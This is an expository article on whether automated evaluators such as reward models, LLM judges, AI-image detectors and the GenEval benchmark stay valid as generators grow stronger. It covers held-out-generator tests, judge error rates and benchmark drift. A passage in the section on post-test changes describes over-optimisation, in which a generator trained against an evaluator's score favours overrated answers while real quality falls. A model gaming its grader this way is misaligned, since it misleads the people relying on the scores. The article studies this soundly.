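# Will automated evaluators stay valid as the systems they grade become stronger?

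## What a held-out-generator test measures

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers rely on evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and a single project may need grades for millions of answers. Some evaluators are small models with one job, such as rating translations or flagging machine-made images. Others are reward models, which learn from human preferences to score outputs. Developers then train another model to raise that score. Developers also increasingly use large language models (LLMs) as evaluators, called LLM judges, to read and grade another model's answers.

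Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds. A second program marks each reply right or wrong, and once a month a supervisor grades 200 replies by hand. The chatbot is the generator, the system being graded, and the marking program is the evaluator. The supervisor's verdicts are the human standard, which the shop can use to check the evaluator. In other settings, the human standard may be votes, ratings or an answer key. The evaluator is valid to the extent that its marks support the conclusions the shop draws from them, such as that this month's chatbot is better than last month's.

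Now the shop buys a much better chatbot and keeps the marking program. To check whether the marks still mean the same thing, the supervisor could read another 200 replies, but the shop bought the program largely to avoid that. A researcher who publishes an evaluator for general use cannot do even this for chatbots that do not exist yet. The usual substitute is to test the evaluator on a generator whose outputs were not used to build it.

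### How people check an evaluator

In the simplest check, a person and the evaluator each pick the better of two answers to the same question. The evaluator's accuracy is the share of pairs on which their picks match. Guessing gives 50%. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argued in *Balanced Accuracy* that plain accuracy misleads when an evaluator marks answers one at a time, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. An evaluator that accepts every answer is 90% accurate on a generator that is right 90% of the time, but 30% accurate on one that is right 30% of the time. Two other measures do not depend on this mix: the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts, and the true negative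 rate, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

With these two rates one can work out how far a raw score will be off. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the share that the evaluator marks correct will on average be

p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

where TPR and TNR are the two rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took the case of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It flatters every generator whose true accuracy is below 75% and marks down every generator above that. Put numbers in: a generator that is right 50% of the time comes out at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time comes out at 84%. The order survives, but a gap of 40 points has shrunk to 24. The shrinkage factor is always TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.6, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. At a J of 0 the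 evaluator cannot separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

All of this assumes that the two rates stay the same from one generator to the next, which they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Its J was 0.53 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those of Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was actually better by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw marks put it 11.5 points behind. A standard statistical correction, using error rates measured once and applied to both models, increased that gap to 21.8 points. On mathematics questions, the same judge had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, so the rates do not always vary this much. Still, an evaluator's error rates evidently depend on the generator it is judging, and rates measured on today's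 generators may not hold for future ones.

Agreement also depends on the level of measurement. At item level, researchers compare the evaluator's judgments of single outputs with people's. At system level, they rank systems by the evaluator's average scores and compare that ranking with people's. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random errors on single outputs tend to cancel in an average, so an evaluator can agree poorly with people at item level but well at system level.

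Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges redo 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Every judge agreed poorly with the votes on individual comparisons, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Some of that disagreement must be noise in the voting, because each comparison had only one user's vote. When the judges' verdicts were used to rank nine systems, tau with the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The two best judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order and the worst put 21, compared with 18 expected by chance. Some judges can therefore produce a good ranking from poor verdicts on individual comparisons, but not reliably.

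How well a judge ranks systems depends heavily on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges ranked the items well when their errors fell mostly on pairs of near-equal quality, and badly when they fell on pairs far apart in quality. Confusing near-equals therefore matters little when ranking a mixed field, but it matters more when comparing the leading systems, which tend to be close in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of evaluation for search engines, notes that adding systems of widely varying quality to the pool raises the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the top contenders. A high correlation over weak and strong generators together is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank the strong ones.

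### Holding out a generator

In a held-out-generator test, a researcher has several generators answer the same tasks and obtains a verdict on every answer from the human standard. She sets aside one generator's answers, trains or tunes the evaluator on the rest, and then compares the evaluator's verdicts on the set-aside answers with those of the standard. A thorough researcher repeats this with each generator in turn and averages the results.

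One real example is EORM (Energy Outcome Reward Model), a very small evaluator, with 55 million parameters, that ranks solutions to mathematics problems. A language model writes many solutions to one problem, EORM assigns each a number called its energy, and the solution with the lowest energy becomes the final answer. EORM is trained on groups of solutions to the same problem, each labeled by whether it reached the correct answer. For each pair of a correct solution and a wrong one, the training penalty is log(1 + exp(E(correct) − E(wrong))), where E is the energy. The penalty is large when the correct solution has the higher energy, so training lowers the energy of correct solutions and raises the energy of wrong ones.

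EORM's developers used five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model, they trained a version of EORM on solutions from the other four, then had it choose among 256 solutions from the held-out model. The training solutions were for problems in the training portions of GSM8k (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the test problems came from the test portions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

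| Held-out model | Collection | Model alone | EORM trained on the other four | EORM trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8k | 14.6 | 38.5 | 75.6 |
| | MATH | 2.5 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8k | 42.9 | 76.0 | 91.0 |
| | MATH | 12.9 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8k | 64.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| | MATH | 36.2 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8k | 76.6 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
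| | MATH | 28.9 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8k | 89.5 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| | MATH | 63.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The developers concluded that EORM learns features of correct reasoning that carry over to unfamiliar models. Nine of the ten comparisons show a gain. The developers also reported that EORM raised Llama 3's score on GSM8k from 42.9% to 76.6%, but 42.9% is Mistral's starting score; Llama 3 started at 76.6% and did not improve. In all ten comparisons, the version trained on the target model's own solutions did better, often by a wide margin, so familiarity with a particular generator helps considerably.

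In four of the five rounds, the held-out model was weaker than at least one of the models EORM had trained on. Qwen 2.5 was the best of the five on both collections, and its solutions were in the training data whenever another model was held out. Only the round that held out Qwen tested EORM on a generator stronger than any it had trained on, and there EORM added less than one point to Qwen's score on each collection. The developers note that this result is close to the fully trained version's, but Qwen's score with no ranker is nearly as close. GSM8k left little room for improvement, but Qwen had left more than a third of the MATH problems unsolved, so lack of room is a weaker explanation for the small gain there.

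Results were better in a further trial on four harder sets of exam problems, with 64 solutions to choose from. The version of EORM that had never trained on Qwen raised Qwen's average from 61.1% to 64.4%, while the fully trained version raised it to 74.3%. Llama 3 also gained 3.3 points when held out in the same way. None of these figures isolates EORM's error rates, because the final score also depends on how many of the candidate solutions are correct. The evidence is limited because it covers only one strong model, with mixed results.

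Researchers still use this design. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small sets of checks, written as Python programs, from GPT-4.1's outputs and then applies them to a different model's outputs. Many of the checks transferred well, improving F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses, by up to 54.4 points. Some transferred only weakly, and in a few settings they brought no gain or a slight loss.

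There is a good case for running such tests. An evaluator that trains on a handful of generators can do well by learning their habits: a phrase that one model favours when it is guessing, or the way another lays out its equations. It would then be recognising authors and not errors, and a test on fresh outputs from the same generators would never expose this. A new generator lacks those habits, so an evaluator that depends on them should fail. Passing the test rules out that kind of memorising, which is a real danger; Collot and colleagues likewise want any set of labelled examples for checking a judge to include several models, so as to catch biases specific to one. And if the next generator to be graded is a rival of similar size and skill, the test answers almost exactly the question its user has. (Habits that every generator in the pool shares will still slip through.)

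### Unseen is not the same as stronger

The difficulty is knowing what the average over held-out generators estimates. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the equivalent procedure for image classifiers that must handle unfamiliar kinds of picture: leave out one domain, such as photographs or sketches, train on the others, test on the one left out, and average over all the choices. According to the paper, this procedure assumes that the training domains and the future domain are all drawn from the same population of domains, or "meta-distribution", and that the goal is good average performance over that population.

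With evaluators, the domains are generators, so the average estimates how well the evaluator will do on another generator from the population that supplied the pool. Next year's best generator is built to beat everything in the pool, so it will be stronger than all of those generators rather than a random draw from the same population.

The average accuracy from a held-out-generator test can overstate how accurate an evaluator will be on stronger generators. Suppose five generators solve 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of a set of problems. A researcher holds out each in turn and tests the evaluator on pairs of solutions from that generator, one right and one wrong. The evaluator picks the right solution in 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82% of cases respectively. The researcher correctly reports an average accuracy of 86% on unseen generators, but accuracy falls by two points for every ten-point rise in the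 share of problems a generator solves. If that trend continues, the evaluator will be only 76% accurate on a later generator that solves 90% of the problems.

The researcher was careful, but averaging the five figures hides the decline between them. The average describes a generator in the middle of the pool, one that solves 40% of the problems. Extending the line is also a guess, since accuracy might level off or fall faster, and in other cases there may be no decline at all. The slope would also be hard to see in real data. With 500 pairs per generator, sampling error alone is about three points either way, more than the difference between neighbouring generators in the example.

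Researchers have measured a version of this problem in drug discovery, where chemists train models to predict the biological activity of molecules. The molecules in their data come in families of close relatives. *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* points out that a random split puts relatives in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by interpolating between similar molecules, while its users want predictions for compounds that were unavailable at the time of training. *Beyond the hype* measured the difference with the Matthews correlation, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The methods it compared averaged 0.49 on a random split, and 0.18 when they were trained on results published before 2013 and tested on later ones.

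Those figures can't be carried over to evaluators. Holding out a whole generator is stricter than splitting molecules at random, because it removes everything from one source. But the training set still includes the generator's contemporaries, which were often built with similar data and methods, so the held-out generator has close relatives there, much as a molecule does in a random split. The corresponding remedy is to split generators by release date, as some researchers have done with detectors of AI-generated images.

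### What can change after the test

The outputs, the pressure on the evaluator, and the human standard can all change between a successful test and when the evaluator is used.

Stronger generators make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may be of a different kind, such as a false step in a fluent proof rather than a slip in arithmetic. An evaluator's true negative rate can then fall while its true positive rate holds steady. This loss of error detection matters especially for general-purpose LLM judges. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) argues that a claim that a model has some ability is meaningful only relative to a stated evaluator. The claim means that this evaluator cannot distinguish the model's answers from genuine ones, which can be true because the answers are good or because the evaluator is weak. The paper concludes that developers who put more resources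 into models should also put more into evaluation, which they fail to do if they keep an old evaluator for a new generator.

The pressure to score well on an evaluator is separate from the strength of the generators it grades. In most held-out tests, the generators produced their answers independently of the evaluator. A developer may later train a generator to raise the evaluator's score, or produce thousands of answers and keep the one that scores highest. Both procedures favour answers that the evaluator overrates, and if taken far enough they lead to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls. EORM's test included a mild form of this pressure, since EORM chose one solution from 256. But none of the five models had been trained against EORM's score, and adding more such models would not have shown what happens when one is.

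The human standard can change even if the evaluator and its task stay fixed, because voters' tastes shift and new raters replace old ones. An answer key can also become less useful without being edited. Suppose 3% of its answers are wrong. This hardly matters for a generator that fails 40% of the questions, but for one that fails 2%, most of the apparent errors are errors in the key. An evaluator that agrees with the key perfectly will then be wrong about most of the answers it rejects.

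## Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images scores how likely it is that a picture came from a generator. It does not measure how good the picture is or whether it fits its prompt, as other evaluators such as GenEval do. Detectors are unusually easy to test in one respect, because researchers usually know which of their test images were generated and so don't need raters, whose tastes might shift. But results on detectors have limited bearing on evaluators of quality, because a generator can improve in every way that people notice and still leave a detectable statistical trace, while a worse generator may leave none.

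Researchers in this field began early to test detectors on images from generators held out of training, and these tests became their standard evidence that a detector would work on new generators. Image generators then changed quickly enough that researchers could check the tests' predictions several times.

### One generator in training, ten in the test

In 2019 many of the most realistic synthetic images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. Earlier studies had found that a detector trained on one GAN often failed on others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) got a much better result in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half real and half from a GAN called ProGAN, then tested it on ProGAN and ten generators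 not used in training. These ten included five other GANs, a face-swapping program, and SAN, which sharpens low-resolution photographs.

The key was to damage the training images. The researchers blurred some at random and compressed some as JPEG files, as often happens to pictures online. They measured average precision, which is 100 if the detector scores every fake higher than every real image and about 50 if it guesses. With undamaged training images, average precision was 67.0 on a GAN called GauGAN and 72.2 on another called BigGAN. When each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed, it rose to 98.1 and 88.2. On SAN, the same treatment lowered it from 93.6 to 63.9, probably because blurring removes the fine detail that holds SAN's traces. With both chances cut to 10%, the detector averaged 91.9 over the ten generators it had not been trained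 on.

Average precision doesn't depend on the cut-off above which a detector calls an image fake, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. At the cut-off learned in training, the same detector's accuracy averaged only 78% over the ten, and it was close to chance on SAN and the face swaps.

Wang and colleagues' detector got a stricter test by chance when StyleGAN2, a new and better GAN, appeared after they had written their paper. The detector scored 99.1 on it. They concluded that a detector trained on today's generators can work on future ones, "given that they use similar underlying building blocks". They also warned that this might not last, which is why the title includes "for now".

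### A new family of generators

Image generators soon began to use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, ran Wang and colleagues' detector on images from several such models. On the test with Latent Diffusion, the detector recognised 99.6% of the real images but only 3.1% of the fakes. It caught 4.7% of the fakes from another diffusion model and 4.9% of those from an open-source version of DALL-E, which works differently. Because the detector labelled almost every image real, its overall accuracy was 51% to 52%, close to chance.

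Ojha and colleagues traced this to what the detector had learned. Images from several GANs carry a repeating pattern in their spatial frequencies, which the diffusion images lacked. The detector could do well in training by finding traces of ProGAN, without learning what real photographs have in common. "Real" therefore became what the researchers call a "sink class", which took in anything without the GAN pattern. Moving the cut-off could not fix this, since accuracy on Latent Diffusion reached only 63% even with a cut-off chosen on the test images themselves.

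Ojha and colleagues improved detection by using features that had not been trained for it. They froze CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and trained a single layer on top, still using only ProGAN's fakes. Accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on Latent Diffusion and from 52% to 87% on the DALL-E version. But it was only 74% when Latent Diffusion ran with guidance, a setting that ties the image more closely to its prompt, and 70% on the other diffusion model. Average accuracy over all the test generators was 81% with CLIP frozen, but 61% when they trained all of CLIP on ProGAN's images. The choice of network also mattered, since frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled pictures, did not work.

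### Splitting generators by release date

Unlike the previous two studies, *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Epstein, Jain and colleagues, 2023) planned its test around release dates. The researchers put 14 generators in order of release, from June 2020 to March 2023, and trained a detector on real images and the first generator's fakes. They tested it on all the later generators, added the second generator's fakes to the training set, tested again, and continued this way through the list. At each step, the detector had access to every older generator and no newer one, like a real detector on the day a new generator is released. The design also shows how performance changes as the test generator gets further ahead of the training set.

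The researchers reported the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image. Guessing gives 50%. When the detector was tested on the next generator in the sequence, the AUC was 98% or higher in at least ten of thirteen cases. The share of fakes caught at the fixed cut-off varied much more. For GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI, the AUC was perfect, but the detector caught only 15% of the fakes because most scored below the cut-off, even though they scored above the real images. The catch rate was also low for Adobe's Firefly, the last in the sequence, even after the detector had trained on all thirteen of its predecessors. Performance generally declined as the time between the training generators and the tested generator grew.

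Training a detector on one generator's images helped it detect images from related generators. Adding Latent Diffusion to the training set sharply improved detection of its descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and of Midjourney, whose design is secret. But a shared design did not guarantee this benefit, as GLIDE showed. It has the same broad architecture as the two generators before it, though unlike them it works from text prompts.

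In *AI-GenBench*, Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) extended the design to 36 generators from 2017 to 2024, divided into groups of four. They retrained each detector after every group and tested it on the next. The detector with the highest average AUC, 94%, was right about 84% of the time. The largest drop in performance came with the group containing three versions of Stable Diffusion, and a smaller one came earlier, with the group containing Latent Diffusion. The researchers attributed such drops to major changes in architecture. That explanation fits the smaller drop better than the larger one, because the detectors had already trained on Latent Diffusion before being tested on Stable Diffusion, which is a scaled-up version of it. However, the Stable Diffusion group also included DeepFloyd IF, which has a different design, so the cause of the larger drop can't be determined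 from the group's score.

### Thousands of training generators

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected images from 4,803 generators, nearly all of them variants of latent diffusion from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. To isolate the effect of the number of generators, they fixed the training set at 100,000 images and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333. Detectors trained on more generators detected images from unseen generators better, with steady improvement up to about 1,000 generators, where it began to level off. Detection improved even for GANs, although every generator in these training sets was a latent diffusion model.

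The variety of generators mattered more than their number. A detector trained on images from 19 hand-picked generators of several types did about as well on commercial models as one trained on the thousands of closely related generators, with fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone. On Park and Owens's main test set, their best detector was right 89% of the time. A detector trained on an older collection from eight generators, mostly diffusion models, was right 82% of the time. Another, trained on an older collection from 140 generators, was right 56% of the time, though it had only a tenth as many training images. Ojha and colleagues' detector scored 54%, and Wang and colleagues' scored 51%.

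In these experiments, freezing the network made results worse, the opposite of what Ojha and colleagues found. This is probably because an unfrozen network overfits to the quirks of a single generator when trained on only one, but cannot do so when trained on thousands.

The detector was not trained on images from the 21 generators in the main test set, but those generators were not necessarily newer than its training set, so the result is weaker evidence about future generators. Park and Owens considered the error rates too high for many critical uses.

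### Detectors on current images

Real-world fakes are a harder test. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through a free detection service. On these images, the AUC of Ojha and colleagues' detector was 56%, down from 94% on its original tests. It classified nearly everything as fake, the reverse of the earlier failure. The AUCs of two other open detectors fell from 98% to 53% and from 99% to 52%. The best commercial product was right 82% of the time and caught 71% of the fakes.

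Newer generators are only part of the explanation. People had flagged these images because they were hard to judge, and some were altered photographs or had text laid over them. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it follows one collection of images found online from 2023 to 2025. Over those years, six detection systems caught a shrinking share of the fakes, while false alarms on real images stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern if the generators were what changed.

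None of this shows up any longer in scores on the older tests. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) describes a detector, trained only on ProGAN's fakes, that averages 97.3% on the generators Ojha and colleagues used. In *DetectZoo* (2026), the detectors NPR and AIDE both averaged about 97% on an older set that includes Latent Diffusion.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, including NPR and AIDE, on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. None of the detectors was right more than 55% of the time. NPR was right 52% of the time and AIDE 50%, though these may not be the same trained versions that *DetectZoo* used. AIDE caught one fake in a thousand. Most of the 15 detectors had been trained on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022.

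Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images, half of them from the same 26 generators. AIDE rose to 87%, and Wang and colleagues' 2019 design rose to 85%. So current generators still leave detectable traces, and the detectors' main problem was outdated training data.

However, the retrained detectors did worse on DailyBench, another recent collection. AIDE dropped to 52%, and the best detector, Ding and colleagues' own, dropped from 88.5% to 70%. New generators cannot fully explain this, because at least three of DailyBench's seven generators are also in AIGI-26. Most of AIDE's errors were on real photographs, of which it recognised only 21%. Detectors evidently respond to how a collection was put together as well as to what made the images, so a low score on a new collection does not prove that new generators caused it.

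The newest designs hold up better. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) sorts the results of two detectors by the generator's release date. The table gives the mean AUC in percent.

| Generator released | Number of generators | SimplicityPrevails | SaySee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| 2023 | 6 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| 2024 | 11 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 93.7 | 98.6 |
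| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 88.2 | 96.4 |
| 2026 | 5 | 78.8 | 95.0 |

The two detectors perform almost equally on generators from 2022 or earlier, so a test on those alone would not reveal the 16-point gap on generators from 2026. SaySee's AUC declines only slightly, but at its fixed cut-off the share of fakes it catches falls from 96.9% in the standard test sets to 76.5% in the latest ones.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors trained on the same data. The best, FOX, has an AUC of 96.1% across 33 generators and 93.4% on the 14 released after December 2024. Another falls from 91.5% to 85.6%, and the weakest stays at about 82%.

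### Number, family or date

A generator's release date alone is a poor predictor of how well a detector will handle its images. StyleGAN2 and Latent Diffusion were both newer than Wang and colleagues' training data, but their detector was almost perfect on StyleGAN2 and could barely detect images from Latent Diffusion. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines 21 face-forgery programs from 2016 to 2024. Newer programs were somewhat harder for the detector, and its confidence scores were somewhat less reliable on them. But release date had no significant effect of its own once the analysis accounted for how well the detector handled each program. With only 21 programs, the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that date matters because changes in design, scale and training data accumulate over time.

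A detector was most likely to keep working on a new generator if that generator's architecture resembled those it was trained on. This was true at least in the early years, when similarity separated near-perfect detection from near-total failure. Similarity is not sufficient, as GLIDE and probably Stable Diffusion show. Training on more generators also helped, mainly by making it more likely that one of them resembled the new one.

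Similarity is also the hardest of the three to check in advance. A tester can count the training generators and look up their release dates, but companies such as Midjourney and Adobe do not publish their generators' designs, and the next generator may not have been designed yet.

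## GenEval and three years of image generators

GenEval is an automated test of whether generated images match their prompts. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) introduced it in *GenEval*, and it became a standard benchmark to report for new image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image. Researchers compared its results with human judgments when it was released and again in 2025, after image generators had improved greatly.

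### How GenEval grades a picture

A program generated the test's 553 short prompts from templates. They cover six tasks: one object; two objects; two to four objects of one kind; an object of a given colour; two objects in a given position; and two objects, each of a given colour. The objects are the 80 kinds labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Because the program combined words at random, some prompts describe scenes that people are unlikely to photograph, such as a toothbrush above a bus.

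Grading starts with Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO's photographs. It outlines and names each object it finds and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. GenEval accepts objects with a score above 0.3. In the counting task it requires 0.9, because the detector tended to report too many objects when an image contained several of the same kind.

For colour, GenEval crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among ten colours. (CLIP is the network, trained to match images with captions, that Ojha and colleagues used to detect generated images.) For position, it compares the boxes around the two objects. If objects A and B have centres x_A and x_B and widths w_A and w_B, B counts as being to the right of A when

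x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

The margin keeps GenEval from assigning a direction to two objects that are almost in the same place. A picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The generator produces four pictures per prompt, and its score is its pass rate averaged over the six tasks.

### The check at release

Ghosh and colleagues had people label 1,200 pictures, with five annotators for each. A third came from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third came from the generator IF-XL, and the rest were existing web images that best matched the prompts. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

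The detector had not been trained on generated pictures, so both generators were new to it. However, the researchers chose the 0.9 threshold and the position margin to fit these same human labels. Agreement stayed at about 82% when they tested each setting on labels left out of the tuning, so the tuning probably raised GenEval's measured agreement very little.

The overall scores were an early warning. People passed 42% of the web images, 57% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 72% of IF-XL's, while GenEval passed 35%, 50% and 61%. GenEval scored all three sources too low, and its gap from the human score was largest for the best one. It still ranked the three correctly, and the comparison is rough because the human figures cover only 100 prompts per source. Ghosh and colleagues also warned that detectors trained on photographs do poorly on clip art and other unfamiliar styles.

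### The 2025 re-audit

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the human check with eight generators released from 2022 to 2025. Each generated one picture for every prompt. Six also generated pictures from rewritten prompts, since developers now often have a language model expand a short prompt before passing it to the generator. Three annotators judged each picture, for 23,226 judgments in all, and the majority decided. Annotators answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, so that they would not mark a picture as a mismatch just because it was ugly.

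The table lists the generators in order of release, with scores in percent. Each gap is the human score minus the GenEval score. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown.

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
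| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

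GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgment on the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low on the newest. Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for this movement away from human judgment when the grader stays fixed while the pictures change. Papers on new generators often report gains of two or three points, far less than the 17.7-point error.

The error also reversed the order of two leading generators. With the original prompts, GenEval put Bagel 3.4 points ahead of Gemini, while people put Gemini 5.4 points ahead of Bagel. GenEval scored Gemini 17.7 points below its human score, but Bagel only 8.9 points below. A developer who relied on GenEval would have picked the weaker generator. The high overall correlation hid this serious error, since GenEval agreed with people on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs of generators, a Kendall's tau of 0.79. The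 other two pairs it reversed were less than two points apart in the human scores.

GenEval's strictness also hid saturation. People scored the four strongest generators between 94.8% and 96.7% on rewritten prompts, so the test could barely separate them. GenEval scored the same four between 79.6% and 87.2%, which suggested real differences and plenty of room for improvement. Kamath and colleagues conclude from FLUX.1-dev's release in August 2024 that the test had been saturated for more than a year.

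The human standard also changed between the studies. People passed 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures in the first study but 42.5% in the second, which used different questions and more prompts. This makes it hard to compare GenEval's error at release with its error in 2025. The widening gap within the re-audit isn't affected, because the annotators judged all eight generators under the same instructions.

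### How much of the gap is drift

The gap can widen without the grader becoming less accurate. Suppose GenEval accepted 87% of correct pictures and rejected 86% of wrong ones, whichever generator drew them. By the formula for raw scores given earlier, a generator that is right 42.5% of the time, like Stable Diffusion 2.1, would score 45%. One that is right 93.1% of the time, like Gemini, would score 82%. The gap would grow from about −2 points to 11 because a better generator produces more correct pictures for GenEval to reject by mistake.

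These two rates were chosen to fit the re-audit. With the original prompts, they reproduce GenEval's score to within two points for six of the eight generators. GenEval scored the other two lower than the rates imply, FLUX.1-dev by about 4.5 points and Gemini by 6.6. So most of the widening could come from a weakness that GenEval had from the start. Ghosh and colleagues could have used their labels to measure both rates at release, which might have revealed much of the problem in advance.

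Fixed rates cannot explain everything, though, because they would keep the generators in the right order on average, and GenEval reversed Bagel and Gemini. With 553 pictures from each, the 5.4-point lead in the human scores is unlikely to be chance. GenEval evidently rejected correct pictures from some generators more often than from others.

### Why correct pictures fail

Kamath and colleagues blame the detector's training photographs. In COCO, a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. The detector recognised the table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew but mistook Bagel's for a bench, so GenEval marked a correct picture wrong. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and hands while its birds are often in the sky. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues,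 2026) shows similar failures on artistic styles.

This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the failure of AI-image detectors on new families of generators. But it is based on examples, since the re-audit did not test whether a better detector would close the gap. Some of GenEval's other rules also penalise correct pictures. For example, a picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

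A later audit points to several causes of GenEval's errors. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks each picture against the prompt and then edits or redraws it. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's pictures, but when the researchers had GPT-5.5 recheck them, it judged 190 (84%) to be correct. Of these, 104 came from the two colour tasks, 35 from counting and 32 from position. In some cases the detector had missed an object, such as a blue carrot. In others the colour step had named the wrong colour, such as calling a red apple pink.

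GPT-5.5 can also misjudge pictures, and it was given only the ones GenEval rejected, so the audit did not measure how often GenEval accepted wrong pictures. But Kamath and colleagues' human scores suggest a similar figure. With rewritten prompts, GenEval rejected 17.9% of Gemini's pictures, while people rejected 3.3%. People must therefore have judged at least four-fifths of GenEval's rejected pictures correct.

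Developers still report GenEval scores, as in *InternVL-U* (2026) and *Mamoda2.5* (2026). *Mamoda2.5* lists Qwen-Image at 0.87 and FLUX.1-dev at 0.67, but Kamath and colleagues' annotators put those two generators within a point of each other when both had rewritten prompts. Some developers also adapt their pictures to the grader. The prompt-rewriting instructions in *Lens* (2026) call for a picture that is easy to draw "in a way that GenEval can verify". That may prevent unfair rejections, but the score then partly reflects how well the developer has adapted its pictures to an old detector.

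### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has harder prompts and a new grader. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best in the human study, where people judged 85.3% of its atoms correct but only 35.8% of its pictures entirely correct. This leaves plenty of room to tell generators apart, provided that the grader is accurate.

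The new grader, Soft-TIFA, replaces the object detector with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Soft-TIFA asks it one question per atom, such as how many bicycles there are, and records the probability it gives to the right answer. For N atoms with probabilities p₁ to p_N, there are two ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

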